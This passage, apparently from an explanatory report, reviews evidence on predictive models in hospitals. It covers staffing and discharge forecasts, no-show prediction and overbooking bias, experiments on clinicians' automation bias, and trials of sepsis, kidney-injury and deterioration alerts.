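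It is unclear how much of the saving came from the forecasts. The department had on average 3.5 fewer nurses on duty than the system recommended. For day shifts, managers reported following the recommendation only 17% of the time, and 41% of the time they said they could not find enough nurses. If they had filled every recommended shift, about 22 nurses would have been on duty, slightly more than before the trial. The department may therefore have saved money largely because it could not hire the nurses the system recommended. Hu and colleagues give the system more credit, because staffing followed patient numbers more closely than before.

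The shortfall also seems to have made patients wait longer. Waits were about two minutes longer for each nurse below the recommended number, and a further 2.3 minutes longer when staffing was more than 20% too low. Other changes could explain some of the results, since the study covered one department from May to September and had no comparison hospital. It did not measure deaths, injuries or late treatment, so it cannot show whether the cheaper staffing was safe.

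### Forecasts of admissions and discharges

Other forecasts are meant to shorten boarding by helping hospitals find beds sooner. Researchers have tested such tools since at least 2009, when one team tried a forecast of emergency-department crowding at five sites. Most newer research still measures only the forecasts' accuracy.

Mount Sinai, a health system in New York, tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need admission, before a doctor has ordered it. Health Tech World's *AI could help emergency rooms predict admissions and guide care, study finds* (2025) describes a two-month study of nearly 50,000 visits to seven hospitals. More than 500 nurses made their own predictions when patients arrived, which the researchers compared with the model's. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not significantly improve accuracy.

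The study was prospective, so the researchers collected the predictions before they knew the outcomes, which is a better test than running a model on old records. The study did not measure whether patients reached a ward sooner or came to less harm. Mount Sinai left the study of boarding times and patient flow to the next phase. An early prediction helps only if the hospital can use the extra hours to prepare a bed. If the hospital holds a bed for someone who then goes home, another patient may wait longer.

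A hospital also needs to know how many beds will become free. Many hospitals keep some ward beds empty for patients coming out of surgery or intensive care, even while emergency patients wait. A good forecast of the afternoon's discharges would let them give some of those beds to waiting emergency patients in the morning. Acosta-Perez, Boutilier and colleagues, in *Toward Real-Time Discharge Volume Predictions in Multisite Health Care Systems*, tested such forecasts on 174,799 past discharges from two hospitals in the same US network.

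| | 505-bed hospital | 56-bed hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Error at noon in forecasting afternoon discharges | 11% | 24% |
| Error four hours earlier | 16% | 35% |
| Average error for the next four hours, in beds | 2.8 | 1.4 |

Part of the difference arises because the small hospital discharged about six patients in four hours and the large one about 21, so an error of one patient is a much larger share of the small hospital's total. Acosta-Perez and colleagues also suggest that the large hospital had more data and more standardised ways of discharging patients. Giving each model data from the other hospital did not help.

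They warn that errors in the early forecast could leave surgical patients without a bed after their operations. A manager can guard against this by using the staffing rule in reverse. If leaving a patient without a bed is four times as bad as leaving a bed empty, she should promise only as many beds as she has an 80% chance of getting. At the large hospital, she could count on about 18 of a forecast 21 discharges, assuming the errors follow a bell curve. At the small one, she could count on only four or five of a forecast six.

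A manager planning beds needs to know the likely range of discharges, but the study's models gave only a single number. Some of the data they use may also arrive too late for live forecasts, since hospital databases may update only once a day. The study measured only forecast error, so it doesn't show whether the forecasts would shorten waits or how often using them would leave someone without a bed.

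### Predicting missed appointments

Epic sells a model that predicts which patients will miss appointments, and more than 142 health care organisations use it. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* (Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues, 2025) tested the model's first version on 92,457 adults at 12 community clinics in north Texas, where patients missed 23% of appointments. The AUROC was 0.58, not much better than guessing.

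The average prediction was almost exactly right, but the individual predictions were much too extreme. The calibration slope was 0.41 when it should be 1, so the real differences in risk between patients, measured in log-odds, were only about 41% as large as the model predicted. If the model was correct for patients at the average risk of 23%, patients given a 50% risk of missing an appointment had a true risk of about 33%, and those given a 10% risk had a true risk of about 17%.

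The harm from such errors depends on what the clinic does with the prediction. If staff phone the patients most likely to miss an appointment, a false alarm wastes a call, and a missed case leaves someone without a reminder they needed. Agovi and colleagues found that phoning the flagged patients was better than phoning everyone or no one only at some threshold risks between 20% and 30%. At a threshold of 25%, a clinic accepts three unneeded calls for each useful one. If a reminder costs almost nothing, as an automatic text message does, the clinic would do better to send one to everyone.

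The model also predicted about 14% fewer missed appointments among Black patients than occurred. A clinic that used it to choose whom to phone could therefore overlook some Black patients who needed a call. The study tracked attendance but not patients' health, so it cannot show whether missed reminders led to late diagnoses or untreated illness.

### Double-booking the patients judged unreliable

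Some clinics book two patients into the same slot in case one does not come. In predictive overbooking, software uses each patient's predicted chance of attending to decide which patients share a slot. Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022) give an example with five patients and four half-hour slots in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*. The software makes the best use of the doctor's time by putting the two patients least likely to attend into one slot and the next least likely into the slot after it. If both patients in the shared slot come, one waits half an hour, and the patient in the following slot is delayed too. The patients predicted to be most likely to attend get the slots with little or no wait.

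Poor calibration makes these waits more common than the clinic expects. If a model gives two patients a 50% chance each of attending, the clinic will expect both to come 25% of the time. If each really has a two-thirds chance, as the Texas figures suggest, both will come about 44% of the time.

In US data, Black patients have missed more appointments on average, which Shanklin and colleagues trace largely to poverty and other disadvantages. Scheduling software designed only for efficiency therefore puts Black patients into double-booked slots more often, even if its predictions are accurate, and their expected waits are longer. A Black patient who has never missed an appointment may also get a worse slot because of her postcode or employment status.

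Shanklin and colleagues compare four ways to fix this, using results from earlier experiments by Samorani and others. They judge each schedule by a combination of patients' waiting time and doctors' idle time and overtime. They measure the loss of efficiency against the schedule that ignores fairness.

| Repair | Loss of efficiency | Remaining racial gap in waits |
|---|---|---|
| Give every patient the same predicted chance of attending | 14% | None |
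| Remove social and economic data from the model | 4% | 10% |
| Minimise the wait of whichever patients would wait longest | 4% | 8% |
| Minimise the wait of the racial group that would wait longest | 1% | Not statistically significant |

Removing the social and economic data still leaves a gap between racial groups because a patient's record of missed appointments correlates with race. The easiest fix keeps the predictions and changes the objective that the scheduling software optimizes. However, this requires using each patient's race, which some clinics may be reluctant to do. Shanklin and colleagues think US rules are less likely to forbid this in scheduling than in diagnosis, but they say the law is unsettled.

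These experiments compared waits under different scheduling rules and did not test whether longer waits made anyone's health worse. Longer waits could harm health by discouraging patients from coming back. Shanklin and colleagues describe a cycle in which people who miss appointments find it harder to get care and may then stop seeking it. The prediction that a patient will not attend would then be self-fulfilling.

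## Experiments with clinicians who receive wrong predictions

Hospitals usually leave the final decision to a person, who can ignore a sepsis alert or overrule a staffing forecast. If people reliably caught a model's mistakes, few of those mistakes would reach a patient. Researchers test whether clinicians catch them by showing them wrong predictions and seeing how their decisions change. Clinicians often follow the model when their own judgement would have been better, a tendency called automation bias. But in some experiments they rejected most of the bad advice, and comparing the experiments gives some idea of when a hospital can rely on its staff to catch errors.

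### A model biased on purpose

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a randomised trial in JAMA. The Hospitalist reports that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part. Each read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases had no model predictions, six had a model's predictions, and one had advice from an imaginary colleague.

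The researchers had deliberately biased the model for some of the six. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. About half of the participants also saw a heatmap that explained the prediction by showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. When the model was biased, the heatmap highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density.

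Without a model, participants made the right diagnosis 73% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the predictions raised or lowered that figure.

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Without explanations, the biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy about four times as much as the standard model raised it. On these figures, clinicians would be more accurate with no model if more than about one case in five came with biased output. Most of the drop was in specificity, so the added errors were mainly diagnoses of conditions that patients did not have.

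### Withholding doubtful predictions

One possible remedy is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this on similar cases with 259 clinicians. Everyone treated three patients unaided. For the next six, one group saw all of the model's predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The following results cover the conditions that the model got wrong, plus a few that it got right but whose predictions the researchers hid to make the system more realistic.

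| | Clinician alone | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions stopped the overtreatment but not the undertreatment. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction for a negative one, even though they had to tick a box beforehand to confirm that it wasn't. They may also have focused on the conditions for which they could still see a prediction. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real system would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, so withholding them would probably help less.

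Among the 78 clinicians who had used a decision-support tool before, withholding the wrong predictions fully restored accuracy. Training might therefore help, though these clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the experiment did not train anyone. It also did not test a milder way of displaying uncertainty, such as showing a range around each score.

### Why explanations did not help

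Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had made the faulty explanations obvious and expected participants to notice them. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment on predicting patient deterioration that had a similar result. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 nurses rated their concern about ten patients from 0 to 10. Depending on the case, they saw a predicted risk of an emergency (shown as a solid red bar), notes pointing to the relevant data, both or neither. Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, while the worst predictions reduced it by more than 100%. These percentages are based on the concern ratings, so they aren't comparable with Jabbour's figures. The notes had little effect, even when they contradicted the prediction.

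Explanations also add little when a model is mostly right. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions. Adding explanations raised it only to 88.5%, and this further increase was not statistically significant.

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction, but not whether the prediction is correct. To catch an error, a clinician has to understand the heatmap, recognise that the highlighted area is irrelevant, and then set aside a prediction she has already seen. This may take longer than diagnosing the patient herself.

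### How often wrong output changes a right answer

Experience offers some protection against wrong predictions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly.

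In these experiments, the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong. Real models often fail on cases that clinicians also find hard, so a clinician who agrees with a wrong prediction may not be showing automation bias. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised crossover trial, pathologists saw a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 readings. Their final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of the 120, but in 81 of those 93 they had also been wrong without the model. Only 12 readings changed from right to wrong.

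In other experiments, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the model's output and could then change their answer. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images. After seeing the output, they corrected 384 mistakes and abandoned 46 correct answers. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, which used radiographs, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the feedback was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). So recording a judgement first does not stop wrong output from changing people's minds. It might still reduce the effect, but testing that would require a comparison group who saw the output straight away.

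### Doctors who resisted bad advice

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested 38 intensive-care doctors in a more realistic setting, a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the doctors chose doses of fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They then saw recommendations supposedly from an AI system. For two of the six patients, the recommendations were dangerous, such as a large increase in vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

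The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The figure rises to 92% if it includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have exposed the error. They also said they would stop 29% of the safe recommendations. Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors, who looked at unsafe recommendations for longer than safe ones. They did not spend more time on the explanations or go back to the patient's chart to work out what was wrong.

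Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, also found that physicians could improve on poor advice. They gave 228 US critical-care physicians six complex cases of a kind their model handled badly. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56% of the time, compared with 32% if they had always followed it. Those who saw a less prescriptive form of advice chose the best treatment 43% of the time. The researchers think a simple recommendation, even a weak one, prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment. The comparison with always following the model doesn't show whether physicians would have done better with no advice.

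These results probably differ from Jabbour's partly because some errors are easier to spot. An intensive-care doctor knows roughly which doses are dangerous, whereas pneumonia is a plausible diagnosis for any breathless 85-year-old. Festor and colleagues had also told the doctors in their study that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively. Most wrong risk scores are believable, so a hospital can expect its staff to stop them less often than they stop absurd recommendations.

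### Dismissing true alerts

Staff can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss correct alerts. At Michigan's rates, a nurse who dismissed every sepsis alert would be right about seven times in eight, so she would learn from experience to dismiss them.

If staff followed up only 40% of alerts and could not tell the true ones from the false ones, they would act on about 10 of the 25 true alerts in the example of 1,000 Michigan encounters. The alerts would then lead them to 24% of sepsis cases instead of 60%. A higher threshold that produced only 15 true alerts could help more patients if staff followed up 90% of them, because they would reach 13 or 14.

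In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse in California, estimates that about half of the alerts from his hospital's monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires staff to assess every alert, which takes nurses away from patients they already know are at high risk. This is one nurse's impression, and his employer says it tests and monitors its systems rigorously. UC Davis Health dropped a wearable sensor after trying it for about a year because its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. A nurse there said her colleagues were noticing the sickest patients faster than the device did.

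Hospitals can measure how often staff override a model, but the rate is hard to interpret. Doctors in Festor's study stopped unsafe recommendations almost three times as often as safe ones, but their overall rate of about 47% could be mistaken for general distrust. In the ear-image study, clinicians rejected 21% of the recommendations that conflicted with their first diagnosis, and their final answer was right in only 32% of those cases. Override rates in live use can also reflect factors other than trust. For example, managers in Hu and colleagues' staffing study often departed from the recommendation because they couldn't find enough nurses.

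### Working without the model after getting used to it

Staff who come to depend on a model may perform worse without it than they did before the hospital installed it. The best-known evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues' Polish study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The software in the study marks possible growths on the video rather than giving a risk score, but doctors can come to rely on it in a similar way.

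*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes four centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then used it on some days and not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

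The study was observational, and the patients in the two periods differed. The researchers adjusted for several differences, but Zhou suspects others remained. She also points out that they did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how many adenomas they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani notes that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without the software, nearly doubled to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that people with nearly three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits.

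A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using similar software. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before | With software | After removal |
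|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. For experienced doctors, the result is compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, so it does not rule out a modest loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported better later results among doctors who had trained with such software, but their study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, included only six people.

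The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest any loss may fade once the software is gone. If so, the risk would be highest in the first hours of an unexpected outage, when staff still have the habits they formed with the model. A nurse used to waiting for a sepsis alert might not yet have gone back to checking every patient herself. Neither study tested sepsis care, but a hospital planning for outages shouldn't assume its staff will perform as well as they did before they had the model. It could check by comparing how quickly they start antibiotics during outages and at other times.

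### From vignettes to wards

Participants in Jabbour's second experiment spent about 20 minutes on it, received a $50 gift card and could not hurt anyone. On a ward, clinicians might check a prediction more carefully because a patient's life depends on it, or less carefully because other patients are waiting. Even Festor's simulated ward put no time pressure on the doctors. Fear of blame could also make clinicians on a ward more likely to accept a prediction. Allan Tucker, another expert who commented on the Polish study, suggests that agreeing with a machine may feel safer than having to defend overruling it.

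Errors were also much more common in most of these experiments than in the pathology trial, where only 2% of predictions were wrong. Participants who see many errors may become suspicious, so the experiments could understate how much people trust a model that is usually right. With sepsis models, this matters most for patients who are not flagged. Staff see so many false alerts that they learn to doubt them. But at Michigan's rates, a nurse who is reassured when there is no alert will be right 98% of the time, so she has little chance to learn that she is relying on the model too much. Jabbour's experiments did not test how people respond to the absence of an alert, because whenever participants had the model's help, they saw either a score for each condition or a message that the model was deferring to them.

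Participants in the vignettes also worked alone, while colleagues on a ward can correct a mistake or pass it on. In Festor's simulation, the nurse tried to talk each doctor into accepting an unsafe recommendation, and two of the 38, both junior, gave in. Scientific American describes a case in Nevada where, after a sepsis alert, the nurse in charge told Adam Hart, who was helping out in the emergency department, to give intravenous fluids to an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter, and warned that her kidneys might not cope and the fluid could end up in her lungs. The nurse in charge told him to do it anyway, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise the woman's blood pressure instead.

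## Trials of alert systems in live use

In the Nevada emergency department, a sepsis alert nearly led to a treatment that could have injured the patient. The same system may help other patients, so a hospital cannot judge from one case whether its alerts do more good than harm. Accuracy figures don't show this either, so researchers compare similar patients treated with and without the system. If the comparison is fair and counts everyone the alerts could affect, it measures the net effect on patients, including those saved by an early antibiotic, those injured by an unneeded treatment, and those who waited while staff answered a false alarm.

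### Ways to compare care with and without an alert

The cleanest method is to randomise individual patients. When a patient first meets the criteria for an alert, the software chooses at random whether to show the alert or only record it. With enough patients, the two groups should differ only in whether staff saw the alerts. But the same staff usually treat both groups, which can distort the result in either direction. If the alerts teach doctors to recognise the condition, the doctors will also give better treatment to patients whose alerts are hidden, and the alert will look less useful than it is. If nurses leave patients in the hidden-alert group to answer alerts, those patients may do worse, and the alert will look more useful than it is.

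Cluster-randomised trials reduce this problem by assigning whole wards, hospitals or shifts. They need more patients than trials that randomise individual patients, because people on the same ward share staff and routines and so tend to have similar outcomes. With m patients in each cluster and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the number of patients needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is about three for 100 patients per ward and a correlation of only 0.02.

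In a stepped-wedge trial, every cluster, such as a hospital, eventually gets the system, but in random order. *Evaluation of a clinical decision rule to guide antibiotic prescription in children* describes a trial in which eight Dutch hospitals began with usual care and switched to the rule in turn. Researchers can compare each hospital with its own past and with hospitals that have not yet switched, which helps them separate the rule's effect from changes that affect every hospital, such as a mild winter.

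Where random assignment is impractical, researchers can estimate the effect of an alert by comparing patients who score just above the alert threshold with those who score just below it. The two groups are much alike, but only the first sets off alerts. In a regression discontinuity study, researchers fit a line relating outcomes to scores on each side of the threshold and treat the gap between the lines at the threshold as the effect of the alert. The estimate applies only to patients near the threshold.

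Before-and-after studies are more reliable if they include wards that never had the alert, since other changes in the hospital are likely to affect those wards too. In *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026) review a study of CHARTwatch, a deterioration model in Canada. The risk of death outside palliative care was 26% lower after the launch. When the researchers allowed for the change on wards without CHARTwatch, the risk was an estimated 21% lower, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 50% lower to 24% higher. The controlled comparison therefore could not rule out that the system made no difference.

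A trial must also be very large to detect a modest change in mortality, because deaths are uncommon. Researchers would need to randomise about 24,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 9% to 8%.

### Kidney alerts and a higher death rate

The most worrying evidence about alerts comes from trials of alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that staff often miss because it causes no symptoms. These alerts apply a fixed rule to blood results and report an injury that has already begun, so they are not predictive models, but the trials test the same step from a warning to a treatment decision.

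Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomised 6,030 patients at six US hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. The software checked for a rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. For half of the patients, a pop-up with a link to suggested tests then appeared when a doctor or other prescriber opened the chart. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group had died, received dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of the usual-care group. Deaths were equally common in both groups overall, but not at every type of hospital.

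| Deaths within 14 days | Usual care | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals (5,265 patients) | 232 (9.0%) | 213 (7.9%) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals (765 patients) | 33 (8.6%) | 59 (15.6%) |
| All six hospitals | 265 (8.9%) | 272 (8.9%) |

At the non-teaching hospitals, patients with alerts were 1.8 times as likely to die as those under usual care, or 1.6 times after adjustment for differences between the groups. The 8.6% death rate under usual care matched the rate at those hospitals two years before the trial, so the gap reflects an unusually high death rate among patients with alerts.

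Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, but it should be read with caution because the researchers had planned to examine each hospital separately, and grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results. Because the overall death rates were equal, any grouping that shows extra deaths in one part must show fewer in the other. The alert group had about 27 more deaths at the non-teaching hospitals than the usual-care rate would predict, and about 27 fewer at the teaching hospitals. Anyone who takes the extra deaths as proof of harm has to explain why the fewer deaths at teaching hospitals aren't a sign of benefit, although that difference is spread over far more patients and could more easily be chance. Wilson and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis for further research, and say it is too early to blame the hospitals' non-teaching status.

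The researchers also checked whether the deaths occurred because the alerts led doctors to give too much intravenous fluid, which can build up in the lungs. Across the trial, 38.4% of patients with alerts had an order for a fluid drip within a day, compared with 34.8% of those without, but this did not explain the deaths. Neither did drugs, kidney consultations, the type of clinician who saw the alert or the number of other alerts on the system. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the alerts may have distracted staff from more important work, or led doctors to do something unnecessary for fear of legal trouble. Larger hospitals may also have had safeguards, such as checks on drug doses, that the smaller ones lacked.

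An outside safety board assessed the trial four times while it was running, but its analyses did not separate results by hospital, which made the problem hard to notice. A hospital group that monitors only its average results could miss harm at one site in the same way.

The alerts at Yale changed treatment only slightly, which might explain why they did not help overall. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a much stronger response from doctors at a hospital in Nanjing, China. The system there sent them a phone message with the blood result and general advice on treatment.

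| | Usual care | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| New intravenous fluids within two days | 61.8% | 82.6% |
| Urine test within two days | 13.0% | 36.2% |
| Anti-inflammatory drugs that can harm the kidneys, within three days | 11.0% | 5.0% |
| Dialysis in hospital | 15.9% | 18.8% |
| Death in hospital | 17.7% | 19.9% |

The doctors followed much of the advice, but kidney function was no better, and the differences in dialysis and deaths were not statistically significant. One weakness of the trial is that the researchers analysed only 2,208 of the 4,536 patients the software had randomised, after removing many who had not qualified. Even so, it suggests that an alert can change what staff do without helping the patient.

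In *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined 13 studies of kidney alerts, covering 41,837 patients. Mortality was 4% lower with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from 11% lower to 3% higher. They concluded that alerts are unlikely to reduce deaths by as much as 10%. Dialysis was 16% more common with alerts, a finding they rate as very low certainty. Alerts may have led to unneeded dialysis, or doctors may have noticed more patients who needed it.

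Results in the kidney research also varied with study design. Li and colleagues counted ten earlier non-randomised studies, and seven reported better outcomes for patients. The three earlier randomised trials found less benefit and some signs of harm. A hospital that read only the non-randomised studies would have had good reason to install the alert.

More specific advice may work better. The Yale team's next trial, with more than 5,000 patients, tested alerts for patients taking drugs that could worsen the injury. The Hospitalist reports that doctors stopped more of these drugs and that outcomes improved in one subgroup.

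### Faster treatment for sepsis

Sepsis alerts have more chance of helping because staff can treat sepsis effectively when they find it early. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine systems in live use, four of them for sepsis. It found that the systems consistently improved the process of care, but the evidence that patients lived longer was weaker.

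In one typical trial, cluster-randomised in a Thai emergency department, 68% of patients received antibiotics within an hour of triage when staff had the alert, compared with 60% under standard care (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*). The trial is not among the four studies that Taj and colleagues found had reported a reduction in deaths.

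In a US trial with 598 emergency patients, an alert system flagged patients and notified a pharmacist. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 under standard care. They also spent an average of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. Notifying the pharmacist may have helped patients get the drugs sooner.

An earlier trial in two intensive-care units reported a much larger effect, with mortality 12.4 percentage points lower when staff had a machine learning alert instead of an older rule-based one. But the trial included only 142 patients, so the difference amounts to about nine deaths, and larger trials have not found an effect close to that size.

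Researchers who tested septic shock alerts in four children's emergency departments found no material effect. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) describes their stepped-wedge trial of models that predict the condition, in which blood pressure becomes dangerously low. Among 1,331 visits by children with suspected sepsis, 39.0% of those in the alert group received antibiotics and fluids within an hour of suspicion, compared with 38.9% of the others. The confidence interval for the odds of shock with alerts ranged from about half to more than double the odds without them, so the trial could have missed a large benefit or harm.

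The children's models may have added little to what clinicians already suspected. According to the trial's registration, copied on trials.co, the team designed them for children whose clinicians already had some suspicion of sepsis, to limit alert fatigue and unnecessary antibiotics. This avoids many false alarms, but the models cannot flag a child whose illness nobody has recognised.

The evidence for COMPOSER, a sepsis model used in two US emergency departments, is more favourable but weaker. The model sends warnings to nurses and labels doubtful cases as indeterminate instead of raising an alarm. The researchers used records from the 705 days before launch to forecast what would have happened without it. Compared with this forecast, mortality among patients with sepsis was 1.9 percentage points lower, and the share who received all the recommended care was 5 points higher. The forecast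 allowed for seasons and some other factors, but not for any unrelated improvement in sepsis care that began around the same time.

### Studies that compare patients by how staff responded

The evidence for TREWS, another US sepsis alert, has a different weakness because the study did not randomly assign the patients it compared. TREWS asks a clinician to confirm each alert. Its researchers monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analysed 6,877 with sepsis whom the alert had identified. Patients whose clinicians responded promptly received antibiotics about 1.8 hours sooner than the others and had better outcomes. But clinicians may respond fastest when the signs of sepsis are obvious and the patient is likely to recover with antibiotics, and more slowly when the patient has several serious illnesses. The patients who got prompt responses would then do better even if the alert had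 no effect.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, used a similar comparison at a Korean hospital. Their model flagged 2,906 ward admissions as being at high risk of cardiac arrest. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of these patients within 24 hours, and 1.06% of them had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the 1,497 for whom staff took no further action.

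Timing alone could have created this gap, because a patient whose heart stops two hours after the alert, before anyone has reassessed him, is counted as having had no response. The percentages correspond to about 15 arrests among patients who got a response and 31 among those who didn't. If eight of those 31 patients had their arrest before staff could reach them, counting them in the response group would make the two rates almost equal. The response team also worked only on weekdays between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m., so patients flagged at night or at weekends may have been less likely to get a response and may have had worse care in other ways. But the patients who got a response had higher risk scores when the alert went off, which would make the alert look less effective than it was.

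### Trials of deterioration and mortality alerts

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports a randomised trial with 15,965 hospital patients, which provides the best evidence that a predictive alert can prevent deaths. A model analysed each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and alerted doctors to patients at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The confidence interval for the reduction in the rate of death ran from 1% to 30%, so the true benefit may be very small. Taj and colleagues note that the effect was concentrated in patients the model rated as high-risk. This makes the result more believable, since only those patients could trigger an alert.

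In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) used regression discontinuity to study Epic's Deterioration Index on four general medical units at Stanford Hospital. When a patient's score reached 65, the system alerted the nurse and the doctor, who then met to go through a checklist of possible causes and preventive steps. The main estimate depends on the 963 patients, out of 9,938 admitted, whose highest score was within seven points of the threshold.

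| Outcome | Change at the threshold, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any escalation (response team call, intensive care or cardiac arrest) | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
| Transfer to intensive care | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
| Response team call or cardiac arrest | −4.1 | −11.3 to 3.1 |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |

Several checks support the design. Patients just above and just below the threshold were similar in age and illnesses, and scores showed no sign of bunching on one side. Escalations did not jump significantly at a score of 65 among patients whose scores the system had calculated without alerting anyone. But the main result stopped being statistically significant when the researchers included patients more than nine points from the threshold. The estimate for deaths is too imprecise to show whether the alerts reduced or increased them.

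In New Jersey, RWJBarnabas Health introduced the same index at one academic hospital and then at ten others. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes how a score above 60 sent an alert to the phones of the hospital's rapid response team, critical-care staff who go to patients on other wards. The system withheld the alert if the patient was already receiving intensive care or comfort care, or had set off a response team or sepsis alert in the past six hours. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the death rate among 23,132 high-risk patients fell from 23.1% before the change to 18.6% after it. The share of these patients seen by a response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%.

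The Stanford study counted a call to the response team as a bad outcome that the alert should prevent, while in the New Jersey study the team's visit was the treatment. If the Stanford doctors held back from calling the team because they had just discussed the patient, the avoided call would count as a success whether or not the patient was better off.

### Why deaths fell with a mediocre score

Edelson and colleagues found Epic's index less accurate than the free NEWS score, yet deaths fell after the New Jersey hospitals began to act on Epic's index. These findings are compatible because the New Jersey researchers compared the index with earlier care, not with a better score. A mediocre score may help patients more than an accurate one if staff act only on the mediocre score and send a critical-care team to the bedside.

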